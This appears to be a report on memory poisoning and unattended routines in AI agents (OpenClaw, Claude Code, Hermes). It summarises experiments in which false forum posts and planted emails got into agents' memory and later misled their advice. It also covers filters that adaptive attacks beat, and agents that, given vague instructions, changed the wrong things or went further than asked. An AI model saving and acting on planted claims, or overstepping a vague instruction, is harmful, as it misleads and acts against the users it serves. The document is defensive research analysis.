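Motwani's strongest safeguard needed a user to approve or reject a doubtful detail before the assistant used it, but routines often run when nobody is there to ask. OpenClaw and Claude Code both offer routines but run them differently. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs in the same conversation as the user's chats, and in March 2026 researchers showed that false claims the assistant had read in the background could end up in its notes and later in its advice. Claude Code starts every run in a new session, but the run can use the owner's accounts without asking for approval.

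### How the heartbeat works

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to its owner's files, tools and chat apps. A program called the gateway passes messages between them and keeps the schedule. The default interval between heartbeats is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation, *Heartbeat*.

When the timer goes off, the gateway sends the model a standing prompt. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation included a prompt that told the agent to read a task file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The owner could list regular checks in that file. OpenClaw's sample checklist includes a quick scan for anything urgent in the inboxes. This request is ambiguous, and the model has to judge what is urgent largely from what the senders wrote.

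The model treats the prompt like any other message from the user. It can search the mailbox or open a web page, and the software adds the results to the context window. By default, this happens in the same session as the owner's chat. This is useful because the model can use what the owner said earlier when it responds to a heartbeat. If Dana used OpenClaw and mentioned in the morning that her meeting had moved, the model could detect during a noon heartbeat that her train booking no longer fitted.

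If the agent finds nothing to report, it replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and the gateway doesn't deliver the reply. Dana sees neither the reply nor the pages the agent read. In the January 2026 version, however, those pages could stay in the session's transcript, and the model could then receive them along with Dana's next question.

They would normally disappear when the session resets, which can happen daily or after a period without use. A claim lasts longer if the agent saves it in its daily notes or in MEMORY.md, a file that loads at the start of each session. The agent may do this because the owner asks it to save what it has learned. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw can also have a language model choose what to save before a long conversation is shortened. In either case, the agent chooses from a transcript that mixes Dana's remarks with text from strangers.

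### Scheduled jobs with their own session

OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs outside the main conversation. *Automation payloads* describes four kinds of job. An isolated job starts each run with a new transcript and none of the earlier conversation. A job with a custom session can build on its own previous runs, which suits a daily report. A job attached to the current conversation runs separately, but it reads a limited part of the recent chat and posts its final answer there. The fourth kind joins the main session, as the heartbeat does.

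An isolated job keeps the pages it reads out of Dana's chat, but OpenClaw writes the job's result into the chat that receives it, according to its *How automations work*. If the result repeats a false claim, the claim enters the chat too, much as SearchGPT's answers carried hostile text to ChatGPT. Dana can at least see the claim there and question it.

An isolated job runs in a separate conversation, but it still loads the agent's workspace files, including MEMORY.md, unless the owner chooses a lighter setup. If the job has permission to edit those files, it could save a false note that the main conversation would load later.

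### False claims on a copy of a social network

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested the heartbeat on MissClaw, a copy of Moltbook that they built from its public code. Moltbook is a social network similar to Reddit whose members are mostly AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 and claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. Using a copy kept false posts away from real agents and kept other activity on Moltbook from affecting the results. Each run had its own forum, and the researchers reset the site between runs.

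They divided the process into exposure, memory and behaviour. The agent first reads a false post during a heartbeat. The claim then stays in the current session, or the agent saves it to long-term memory. Finally, the claim affects an answer to the user. The last two steps resemble the storage and use that Pulipaka and colleagues measured, but here the agent finds the text itself instead of getting it in a document from the user.

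The tests covered three domains, with three cases in each:

- In software security, a post recommended a version of a real software package that had a known security flaw.
- In finance, a post promoted one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a serious weakness in its design.
- In academic references, forum discussions cited papers that did not exist, complete with plausible authors and publication details.

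An attack succeeded if the agent later recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or used the invented reference. The test used five OpenClaw agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personas (written descriptions of how an agent should behave). Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

In the short-term test, the user asked the question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The highest success rate was 61.1%, for the Bold persona, when a forum moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it. Under the same conditions, the rate was 16.7% for the Skeptical persona and averaged about 47% across all five personas. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and the rate fell sharply if even one comment expressed doubt. Somebody on an open forum may well object, which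 would lower the rate, but an attacker can also create several accounts that agree.

Giving the agents a web search tool barely helped in this test. The average fell only to about 44%, and the rate for the Bold persona's financial questions rose from 66.7% to 91.7%. Those two figures seem to come from 12 runs each, so the rise may be due to chance. The agents didn't have to search, and sometimes they searched but still trusted the post.

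### From the forum to long-term memory

For the longer-term tests, the researchers kept the moderator and the unanimous comments. After the heartbeat, they gave each agent some unrelated tasks, asked it to save its notes, and then asked the question in a new session. In one version, the heartbeat sent the agent directly to the false post. In the other, the agent browsed a forum where one post in 20 was false and more harmless posts kept arriving. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent saved the false claim and the percentage in which the claim later misled it when it had no web search.

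| What the user asked | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, mixed forum | Misled later, mixed forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about saving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
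| A request to review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

The study's best-known figures, 91% for saving and 76% for influence in a later session, both come from the bottom row, where the user named the memory file and the agent had gone straight to the false post. The abstract attributes the 91% to "routine memory-saving behavior", which better describes the milder requests. With a polite request and a mixed forum, the claim misled the agent 11.1% of the time, still a high rate for a post the user never saw.

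The 76% end-to-end rate covers both saving and use. Dividing 75.6 by 91.1 suggests that about 83% of the saved claims later misled the agent. Web search helped more here than in the short-term test, reducing the end-to-end rate from 75.6% to 42.2%. One possible reason is that the new session contained only the agent's note, without the moderator's post and the approving comments.

In these tests, the agent never saved a false claim unless the user asked it to save something (the zeros in the top row). This may not hold in every installation, since OpenClaw can be set up to save notes by itself when a conversation gets long. Small samples also limit the comparisons. In the mixed forum, the agent saved less often after a stronger instruction than after a polite request, but the difference appears to be only two runs out of 45.

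### No hidden commands

The false posts made claims that a person might have believed, and other accounts agreed with them. This was memory poisoning without prompt injection. None of the posts gave the agent an order, so a filter for commands would have found nothing, as with the fake reviews in China. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text would probably not have helped much either, because the agent was supposed to learn from what it read.

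Motwani's rule, under which an untrusted note can't start an action without approval, would have stopped some harm of this kind, such as installing the flawed software. It might not have stopped the agent from recommending that software to the user. For advice, the note's source matters more. If OpenClaw recorded that a claim came from a forum post and showed this with the recommendation, the user could judge how much to trust it. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording sources this way, isolating heartbeats, making background activity more visible, and adding stronger checks before the agent uses what it read in a sensitive task. They didn't test any of these measures.

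The study therefore shows that forum posts can affect the agent's advice, but not how much of the risk comes from the shared session. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to repeat the tests with isolated heartbeats, or with posts that the user had asked the agent to read. They also used only one model, which was small and is now old, and posts that did not change in response to the agent. A determined attacker might do better, and a newer model might be harder to mislead. The researchers expect email, workplace chat and news feeds to carry similar risks, and rate the possible harm from email as greater, but they tested only the social network.

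### What OpenClaw changed

The researchers tested the version of OpenClaw from January 24, 2026. On February 16, a contributor proposed a fix, listed as number 17804 in the project's public issue tracker. The change, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, records the transcript's length before each heartbeat and cuts it back to that length if the agent has nothing to report. Its stated purpose was to keep empty exchanges from filling the context window, so any security benefit was a side effect.

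The benefit could still be considerable, because the change would remove a false post from the conversation whenever the heartbeat ended quietly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the wider risk remains because the agent still reads outside text in the user's session. They are right that the fix is incomplete, since it doesn't apply when the agent sends an alert, and shortening the transcript would not undo a note the agent had already saved to a file. But nobody has published a repeat of the experiment on a version with the fix, so the study's rates may be too high for later versions.

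On March 14, the developer George Zhang added an option to run each heartbeat in a new session (*Heartbeat*, 2026). The stated purpose was to reduce token use from about 100,000 tokens per heartbeat to about 2,000 to 5,000 by leaving out the conversation history. This option comes closest to the isolated heartbeats the researchers recommended, but OpenClaw left it off by default.

By October, OpenClaw had also changed the default prompt to refer to a private checklist stored with the heartbeat instead of HEARTBEAT.md, and it told owners to set up regular inbox or calendar checks as separate jobs. A new installation had little reason to read strangers' text in the background until its owner asked for such checks. The agent could also finish a heartbeat silently and leave a short internal summary for the user's next message. This is probably safer than leaving whole web pages in the conversation,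 but the summary could still contain a false claim that the user had not seen.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, as it stood in late November 2026, regular checks are now ordinary scheduled jobs that owners can edit, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs them. Setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider specifies a different interval. It waits until the agent is idle and sends any alert to the owner privately.

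This job still runs in the agent's main conversation, so the design the researchers criticised remains the default under a new name. Owners can change that or delete the job, which OpenClaw won't recreate. Each job can also have a private notepad, which the agent can update and the software includes in later runs. The notepad is useful for a checklist, but it is also a small persistent memory, so a job that starts with a new transcript may still carry something over from its last run.

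OpenClaw now keeps some record of where memory files came from. For a quarantined file, OpenClaw warns that the record holds only the latest tracked write, which may come from a later session than the one that caused the quarantine. An owner tracing a false note could therefore look at the wrong session.

### Claude Code's routines

Anthropic launched routines for Claude Code in April 2026 and still described them as a research preview in July. According to Anthropic's documentation, a routine consists of a prompt, one or more code repositories (the stored files of a software project), and connectors (links to services such as Slack). It runs on servers that Anthropic manages, so it continues when the owner's laptop is closed.

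A routine can start in three ways. The owner can schedule it for a particular time or at regular intervals of at least an hour. Another program can start it over the internet with a secret token, and can send text with the request, such as an error report. It can also start after an event on GitHub, such as a new release or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

Starting a routine after a GitHub event is convenient, but it can let outsiders influence what the routine does. On a public project, a stranger can usually open a pull request, which may both start the routine and supply text for it to read. Owners can filter pull requests by author, label and other details. In one of Anthropic's examples, the routine runs only after a maintainer has added a certain label, so a person has looked at the request first. Error reports may need similar care because they can quote text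 an outsider typed.

Every matching GitHub event starts a new session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two separate runs. Text that the agent reads in one run therefore doesn't automatically enter the next run or the owner's ordinary chats. It could still carry over through the code, as it did in tests by Gadgil and colleagues when Claude Haiku left harmful code in a project. But by default, Claude can save changes only to branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "claude/", and each run normally starts from the project's main version. The next run normally won't see the changes unless someone merges them.

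This default lets a person review the code before it has a lasting effect, but it doesn't cover other services. For example, a routine that writes to a shared task list might read its own entry the following week.

### What replaces approval during a run

Claude Code does not ask for approval while a routine runs. The owner sets limits beforehand by choosing the repositories, connectors and network access, and can review the results afterwards. Anthropic advises giving each routine access only to what it needs, and writing a prompt that explains exactly what to do and what counts as success. A precise prompt leaves the agent less to guess, but the access settings are the stronger protection.

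Some of the defaults don't follow this advice. A new routine includes every connector its owner has linked, and Claude can use all of each connector's tools, including those that change or send things. If Dana has linked her email and creates a routine to summarise a project's open issues, the routine can send email unless she removes the email connector.

The default network setting is stricter and allows connections only to a list of common development services. However, traffic from connectors passes through Anthropic's servers, and the connectors' addresses don't have to be on the list. The setting could stop a routine from sending data to an unknown website, but it would not stop the routine from posting the same data through a connected chat service.

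After a run, the owner can open it, read the full record and decide whether to use the changes. An OpenClaw user saw much less of a quiet heartbeat in January. But the green mark in Anthropic's list of runs means only that the session started and ended without a technical fault, so an owner who checks nothing else could miss a failed or harmful task. Reviewing a run afterwards also can't take back a message the routine has already sent.

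If a scheduled OpenClaw agent needs permission to execute a command, the software sends the owner a request and the job waits. If the owner answers "Always allow", later runs of the job don't need new approval. That is reasonable for a fixed weekly task but riskier for a job that reads new text from strangers each time, because the owner gave permission before that text existed. Commands that an administrator writes directly into a job don't go through these approvals.

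An agent running an isolated job can't ask for clarification either. OpenClaw tells it that nobody is present and that its last message must be the finished result rather than a question or a plan, unless the job's instructions call for one. The agent can report that it failed, but a vague task still encourages it to fill in missing details from its notes or whatever it has just read.

OpenClaw puts more effort into getting consent when a user creates a routine. If a user keeps making similar requests, the agent can offer to schedule the task. It describes the task and the time in plain words, waits for confirmation, and then runs the job once where the user can see the result. This is better than the process Yair exploited in Gemini, where one misunderstood "yes" set up a daily task. But OpenClaw describes these steps as guidance for the model, so planted text might cause the model to skip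 one, leaving only the separate tool restrictions and approvals to stop an attack.

### Whose credentials a routine uses

A Claude Code routine belongs to one person's account and acts with that person's credentials. Its code changes carry the owner's GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from the owner's linked account. This saves setting up a new account for each task. But a colleague who receives a strange request from Dana's account has no obvious sign that a routine sent it, and may trust it because of her name.

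This is another case of the confused deputy problem, this time in a routine that runs unattended. Under the rule David C endorsed, a routine that reads a stranger's pull request should have no more power than the stranger. But a routine connected to Dana's accounts can have nearly as much power as Dana. A separate account with access to one project and one chat channel would limit the damage and make the routine's messages easier to recognise, but it would be another account to manage.

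The token that lets another program start a Claude Code routine is a narrow credential. It works for one routine and can only start it, much like the capabilities that Hardy proposed for files. But anyone who stole the token could also supply text for the run, and the routine might act on that text using all of its access.

OpenClaw limits a job's authority when it saves the job. A job created by an agent can use only the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent can't add more later. If an owner creates a job without specifying any tools, the job gets unrestricted access. For connected tools, OpenClaw keeps the permissions that applied when the owner created or last reauthorised the job, and checks them against current policy before each run. These rules should stop a planted instruction from expanding a job's powers over time, but it could still misuse the powers the job already has,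 such as reading mail and sending replies.

OpenClaw's *Automations* therefore recommends a restricted reader for jobs that start when an email arrives. This is close to David C's rule, because the reader handling a stranger's message has fewer powers than the owner's main assistant.

### The case for a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. It is especially valuable for a routine, because the software can enforce the limits whether or not the owner is watching. Even if a model fails to detect a hostile instruction, it can't open a file outside the sandbox.

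Claude Code's routines run in such an environment by default, away from the owner's computer. According to OpenClaw, its main session runs tools directly on the owner's machine unless the owner sets up a sandbox. Two related assistants are designed with more emphasis on isolation. Zhang and colleagues report that NanoClaw runs agents in separate containers and that IronClaw combines sandboxed tools with encrypted local storage.

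The credentials available inside a sandbox matter as much as the sandbox's restrictions. An agent that can't touch Dana's files can still do harm if it has the password to her company's customer database, and a connector that its owner has deliberately set up lets it reach outside the sandbox. Unattended agents should therefore have few credentials, each with limited permissions, as well as limits on file and network access.

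A sandbox would not have prevented the results on MissClaw. The agents read a forum they were allowed to read, saved notes they were allowed to save, and gave their users bad advice in an ordinary chat.

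## Hermes Agent: a short memory guarded by a text filter

OpenClaw stored the false claims from MissClaw without inspecting them. Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant that does much the same work, scans each memory entry for signs of attack before saving it and keeps its memory very short. The owner can check a short memory easily, but the model reads every entry in every session, including any false ones. The scan can stop crude attacks, but experiments on Hermes and other assistants suggest it will miss many false claims that look ordinary.

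The AI company Nous Research develops Hermes and changes it quickly. The latest stable version listed in Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) is 0.23.4, dated November 23, 2026. It includes about 229 sets of changes made since the previous version. Version 0.24.0 is to follow.

### Two files with a fixed size

Hermes stores its memory in two text files, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. MEMORY.md holds up to 2,200 characters about projects, tools and lessons learned. USER.md holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. Together they hold about 1,300 tokens, typically 13 to 25 entries.

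At the start of each session, the software copies both files whole into the model's standing instructions, with no recall step that could leave a false entry out. The copy then stays fixed until the session ends. If Dana's agent saves a note mid-session, the note goes into the file immediately but joins the standing instructions only in the next session. On a chat app such as Telegram, one session can last for weeks and survive restarts, so a false note could sit in the file for weeks before it takes effect. If Dana deletes a false note, the old copy also stays in the instructions until she starts a new session.

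The agent saves preferences and corrections without being asked. After a turn, it may also review the conversation in the background and save more. By default, these saves need no approval, and the chat shows only a short "Memory updated" line. A more detailed setting previews the change.

Owners can require approval for every save. In the terminal, the agent then asks immediately, while in chat apps and after background reviews it queues the proposed entry. This setting is stricter than Rehberger's rule for ChatGPT, which applied only after the assistant had read outside text, and that is probably why it is off by default. Even when it is off, the background review needs approval to change or remove an existing entry. This protects Dana's true notes from unnoticed changes, but the review can still add a false one without approval.

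### What the software checks

Hermes Agent scans memory entries for invisible characters and for patterns associated with prompt injection, stolen credentials and hidden ways of logging in to the computer. It blocks any entry that contains any of these.

A similar scan covers context files, which tell the agent how to work on a project. Nous Research's *Context Files* lists what the scan checks for, including attempts to override earlier instructions, requests to hide something from the user, hidden web-page elements, and commands that read or send secrets. The software leaves a flagged file out of the session and tells the model it did so. It also scans context files that the agent finds later in subfolders.

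For SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's personality, the effect of a match depends on where the file came from. If the owner wrote it, the software gives a warning but still loads the file, because, Nous Research explains, it may quote an attack phrase as an example of something to refuse. If the file came with somebody else's ready-made profile, a match blocks it. The software uses the file's source because it can't distinguish an attack from a warning about one by the wording alone. It can't do the same for MEMORY.md entries, which are plain text with no record of their source in the format that Nous Research shows.

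According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes Agent also checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder with everything in it or overwriting system settings. When a command matches, a second model approves it if the risk is low, refuses it if it is clearly dangerous and refers it to the user if the case is uncertain. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the software refuses the command. The software always refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, whatever the user has approved.

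During a scheduled job nobody is there to answer, so by default the software refuses any command that matches the list, unless the owner once marked that type of command "always". The software also skips the checks if commands run inside a container (a closed-off environment), because the container protects the owner's machine. But Nous Research warns that code running there can read any credentials the owner has passed into the container and send them out.

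These checks make an unattended job less likely to damage a computer, but they do little about false memories, which can lead the agent to book the wrong hotel or repeat a bad recommendation without running a dangerous command. Hermes also refuses messages from unknown people by default. A stranger therefore can't message Dana's agent directly, but can still send an email that the agent reads for her.

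An August release gave scheduled jobs persistent memory, according to NewReleases' *github NousResearch/hermes-agent v2026.8.19* (2026), so a false note could now affect a briefing that runs while Dana is asleep. Releasebot lists a fix in a test version from November 24 that ensures a scheduled morning brief "stays read-only". A briefing doesn't need to send or change anything, so this limit has little downside.

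### What the size limit does for security

The two files hold 3,575 characters, or about 600 words. Dana could read them in a few minutes, and Hermes has commands for listing, editing and deleting individual entries. The short length is an advantage, since few people would read through hundreds of saved memories. But as with ChatGPT's saved memories, it helps only if Dana reads the entries.

The size limit does much less to keep false entries out. A false hotel preference takes well under 100 characters, and a single one can do harm because Hermes loads it for every request. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a loaded false memory can affect even unrelated tasks. A good search step, which picks out only the entries relevant to a request, would usually leave the false memory out of unrelated tasks.

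Limited space also creates a risk. When a new entry won't fit, the memory tool returns an error with the current entries, and the agent has to choose which ones to shorten or remove before trying again. If it drops Dana's note about the Station Hotel, she loses some protection against false memories as well as a convenience, because Motwani found that a genuine detail from the user made a false one on the same subject less likely to cause a wrong action.

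Nous Research advises merging related entries once memory is more than 80% full. Suppose the file contains Dana's own note about the Station Hotel and a planted note that she prefers the rival for conferences. The agent might merge them into one line saying that she uses the rival for conferences and the Station Hotel otherwise. Dana might remember saying part of it and accept the rest. If she did notice the false part, deleting the entry would also remove the true part.

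We don't know how often a planted entry survives such a merge in Hermes. The main experiment on Hermes, in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured whether false entries got into memory and whether they affected a later session, but not what happened to them when the agent later merged entries. A specific, useful-looking preference seems more likely to survive than a vague remark. Editing can also delete true facts. Nous Research removed a command for replacing an entry because models used it to change one detail and wiped out the other facts in the entry.

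The limit also covers only the two files. Hermes keeps its past conversations in a searchable database with no size limit, and a search returns the original messages rather than summaries. If someone deletes a false entry from MEMORY.md, the agent could therefore still find the false information in the conversation that produced it, which may remain in the database. Owners can also connect an outside memory service, and the agent can write skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. A planted step in a skill wouldn't count toward the 2,200-character limit.

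### A direct test

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compared Hermes with OpenClaw in 3,240 test cases, with both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each case placed one hostile or false item in a web page, email, file or other material for an ordinary task. The researchers then inspected the agent's memory, opened a new session and made a related request. In the table, "stored" is the percentage of items that reached memory, and "used" is the percentage of stored items that affected the later session.

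| What the outside text contained | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember something | 42.67 | 86.33 | 18.25 | 44.23 |
| An instruction that waited for an ordinary reply | 76.00 | 92.76 | 67.89 | 13.79 |
| A claim repeated until it seemed important | 85.17 | 69.86 | 45.10 | 11.31 |
| A false fact presented as ordinary information | 64.50 | 42.12 | 8.33 | 5.93 |
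| An invented record of a successful task | 73.33 | 35.45 | 31.67 | 11.72 |
| An extra step that became part of a skill | 58.33 | 61.67 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Average | 66.67 | 64.70 | 34.25 | 17.40 |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

The paper attributes the difference to Hermes saving freely and loading its whole memory at the start of each session, whereas it says OpenClaw recalled entries only when the agent searched for them. That explanation is plausible but may be too simple, since OpenClaw also loads a MEMORY.md file at the start of a session. Still, the gap in the "used" columns is what one would expect if loading everything makes false entries more influential.

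Hermes stored direct instructions less often than any other attack, and it stored plain false facts more often. The trick of waiting for a reply, which Rehberger had demonstrated on Gemini, worked on both agents.

The experiment tested only one model, and the researchers supplied the emails and web pages as labelled blocks of text instead of having the agent fetch them. The paper also lists the lack of any check before storage among the weaknesses exploited, but Nous Research now describes a scan at that point. Version 0.23.4 may therefore do better against the direct instructions, though there is less reason to expect an improvement against the false facts, because they contain nothing for the scan to match.

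### Why input validation misses so much

David C explained that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data, and a filter in front of the model can't supply one. English has no formal grammar that marks which words are commands, so the filter can only estimate whether a passage will affect the model as an instruction would. Hermes's exception for SOUL.md reflects this problem in a small way.

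Even a perfect detector of instructions would leave the false facts alone, since a planted preference can read exactly like a genuine one.

The effect of a note also depends on what happens later. Suppose the assistant saves a note from an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The note is accurate if the supplier sent the email. If someone else sent it, the note does no damage as long as nobody pays that supplier, but it can cost money if a routine uses it to prepare an invoice a month later. A filter checks the note when it is saved, before anyone knows which later request it will affect.

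*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also tested four filters designed for prompt injection, none of which is the scan that Hermes uses. The best was PromptArmor, which inspects the text with a large language model. It caught 84.44% of attacks with explicit signs, such as an order to save something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary content. Overall, it caught about two thirds of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

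If Dana received 100 emails a day and one was hostile, a filter with those rates would flag about one harmless email a day and miss the hostile one about every third day. That might be tolerable if the filter were one of several defenses. Another filter, DataFilter, caught 23% of the attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless texts, so it would flag about half her mail.

Retraining on examples of memory poisoning didn't help much. PIGuard, a smaller detector, improved from 38.33% to 47.67%, but its false alarms rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor got slightly worse. The paper concludes that the problem is more the task than the training data. That seems right for the false facts, but a better detector could still do better on the explicit attacks.

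Attackers can also change their wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Hermes's code is public, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess much about its defence. Keeping the filter's patterns secret would only delay someone who can test messages on their own copy.

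The scan is still useful. It takes almost no compute, and it will stop people who copy a known attack without changing it. Blocking invisible characters is more reliable, much like removing hidden text from emails. But the scan doesn't check whether an entry is true. Filters on replies to an assistant's clarifying questions have the same weakness.

### Hardened prompts and marked text

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four changes to the model's input, each meant to make the model itself refuse to save false memories. The first added a plain instruction not to save memories in response to commands in outside content. The second started from such an instruction and used a program called GEPA to keep improving it against new attacks. The third put markers around outside text and added a strict reminder not to form memories from anything inside them. The fourth combined the markers with the plain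 instruction.

They tested each defence against the original attack and then against an adaptive attack, in which the attacking program had access to the defended prompt and could refine its attacks against it. The table gives the percentage of false memories about behaviour that each model stored, with the original attack before the slash and the adaptive attack after it. A single 0 means that the model stored none under either attack.

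| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Improved instruction | Marked text | Markers and plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
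| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The plain instruction cut Gemini's rate from 88.6% to zero but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. Claude saved about a fifth of the false memories under the plain instruction and none under any of the three stronger defences.

Kimi K2.6's results show most clearly why testing only against a fixed attack can mislead. With the improved instruction, it stored 6.2% of the false memories against the fixed attack and 64.6% against the adaptive one. DeepSeek also did much worse against the adaptive attack. The paper's text gives its rate as 21.8%, but two tables give 25.2%, which this report uses. The adaptive attack wasn't always stronger than the fixed one, so an attacker with more time might have raised some of the other figures too.

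No defence was best for every model. Under the adaptive attack, Kimi did far better with marked text than with the improved instruction, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek. Hermes owners can choose among models from many companies, so a prompt that protects them with one model might fail when they switch to another.

The same question applies to the background review, which owners can assign to a cheaper model. Nous Research reports that in its tests such a model saved the same memories as the main one. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show how the cheaper model would handle hostile text. Pulipaka and colleagues found large differences in how inexpensive memory managers handle such text.

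With either the plain or the improved instruction, all the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember, so memory can stay useful under the stronger defences. This is a fairly easy test, though, and it doesn't cover a user who wants the assistant to learn something from a document.

### Looking for the attack in the document or in the model

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested two kinds of detector. One, a document scanner, is a separate language model that reads a file before the assistant does, finds the hostile passage and removes it. The best scanner, built on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the passage, on a scale where 1 is presumably perfect.

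An activation probe instead examines activations, the internal numbers a model produces as it reads. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell from these numbers whether a document contained an attack. With only 125 training documents, the probes scored above 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a model processes a hostile document differently even when it goes on to follow the document's instructions.

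Probes need access to the model's activations. A Hermes owner could use one with an open model on their own computer, but not with a commercial model accessed over the internet, unless the company running it provided the probe. A probe also has to be prepared for each model. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one model to another, it did no better than guessing. A mathematical step that aligned the two models' activations raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.85.

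Both detectors look more promising than Hermes's list of patterns, but their scores come from attacks in which the document contains an instruction pattern designed to get something saved. The posts on MissClaw had no such pattern, and neither would a supplier's false bank details. A probe that recognises the pressure to save something might therefore miss a plain lie. Kimi's result shows that the probe would also need testing against attackers who had practised on it.

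### Thirty mornings with a good filter

Suppose a filter misses only 5% of hostile messages, which is much better than PromptArmor managed. Dana's routine runs every morning for 30 days, and one hostile message arrives each day. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one message gets through is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785

or 78.5%. Assume for now that every missed message succeeds. Without memory, each one affects only that morning's run, so the average number of affected runs is

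30 × 0.05 = 1.5

With memory, a missed message can leave an entry that affects every run from then on. The chance that this has happened by day k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Adding up those chances for all 30 days gives

(1 − 0.95) + (1 − 0.95²) + … + (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 15.1

So the same filter allows about 15 bad mornings instead of one or two, because each error now lasts. Even if the filter missed only 1% of messages, the average with memory would still be about four bad runs, compared with 0.3 without it.

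Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. Few people receive a carefully written attack every day, and a message that gets past the filter works only if the model saves it and later acts on it. If that happened with 40% of the messages the filter missed, the chance of at least one success in 30 days would fall to about 45%, and the average number of affected runs to about eight.

Independence matters even more, because a fixed list of patterns produces the same result every time it checks the same text. If an attacker sent the same message on all 30 mornings, the filter would either stop every copy or miss every copy, and the chance of any miss would be 5% rather than 78.5%. An attacker who varies the message gets something closer to 30 separate chances, and one who learns from each failure could do better. The filter is therefore much stronger against bulk mail than against someone targeting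 Dana.

Hermes's size limit helps most after the filter has failed. If Dana read her two files at the end of each week and removed anything false, the average number of affected mornings would drop from 15 to about five, as long as she recognised the false entry each time. Hermes could also protect her in the days before she checks by storing doubtful entries without using them to guide bookings.

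## Unclear requests and the danger in asking for clarification

A filter such as Hermes's can check a note before the assistant saves it, but it can't supply a detail that the user left out. If Dana types "book a hotel for the Leeds meeting" and her assistant can't tell which hotel she wants, it can ask her, guess or stop. Researchers usually recommend asking, but in May 2026 a team led by the AI data company Scale AI found that most of the models it tested followed hostile instructions far more often when the instructions came in reply to a question the model had asked. Asking also does little for a user who hands over a whole list of jobs, because the assistant then expects to find instructions in what it reads.

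### Asking, guessing and stopping

A manager who tells an assistant to "give Sarah a bonus" hasn't specified which Sarah, how much or why. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which gives this example, argues that an assistant that fills in these details itself is making the manager's decision. The assistant should name the missing details, ask only for those and, once it has them, restate what it will do.

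*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants know when not to act, also accepts a list of candidates for the user to choose from. It gives no credit for a warning that comes after the assistant has acted. *AgentHabit* (2026) lists a middle option, in which the assistant acts but tells the user what it assumed. That is fine for a draft Dana will read before anyone else does, but not for a payment.

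Guessing does damage even when nobody is attacking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave programming agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance instructions, such as deleting old branches of a project's code. The agents didn't need approval for anything. In the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the model and the software around it. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, which would be 27.0% to 46.3%.)

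Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the instruction identified the target exactly, the agents took the right action and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description, they did so in only 8.6%. The agents acted almost as often on a shared production system, where a mistake could not be undone, as on a contained one (64.0% of runs against 65.5%).

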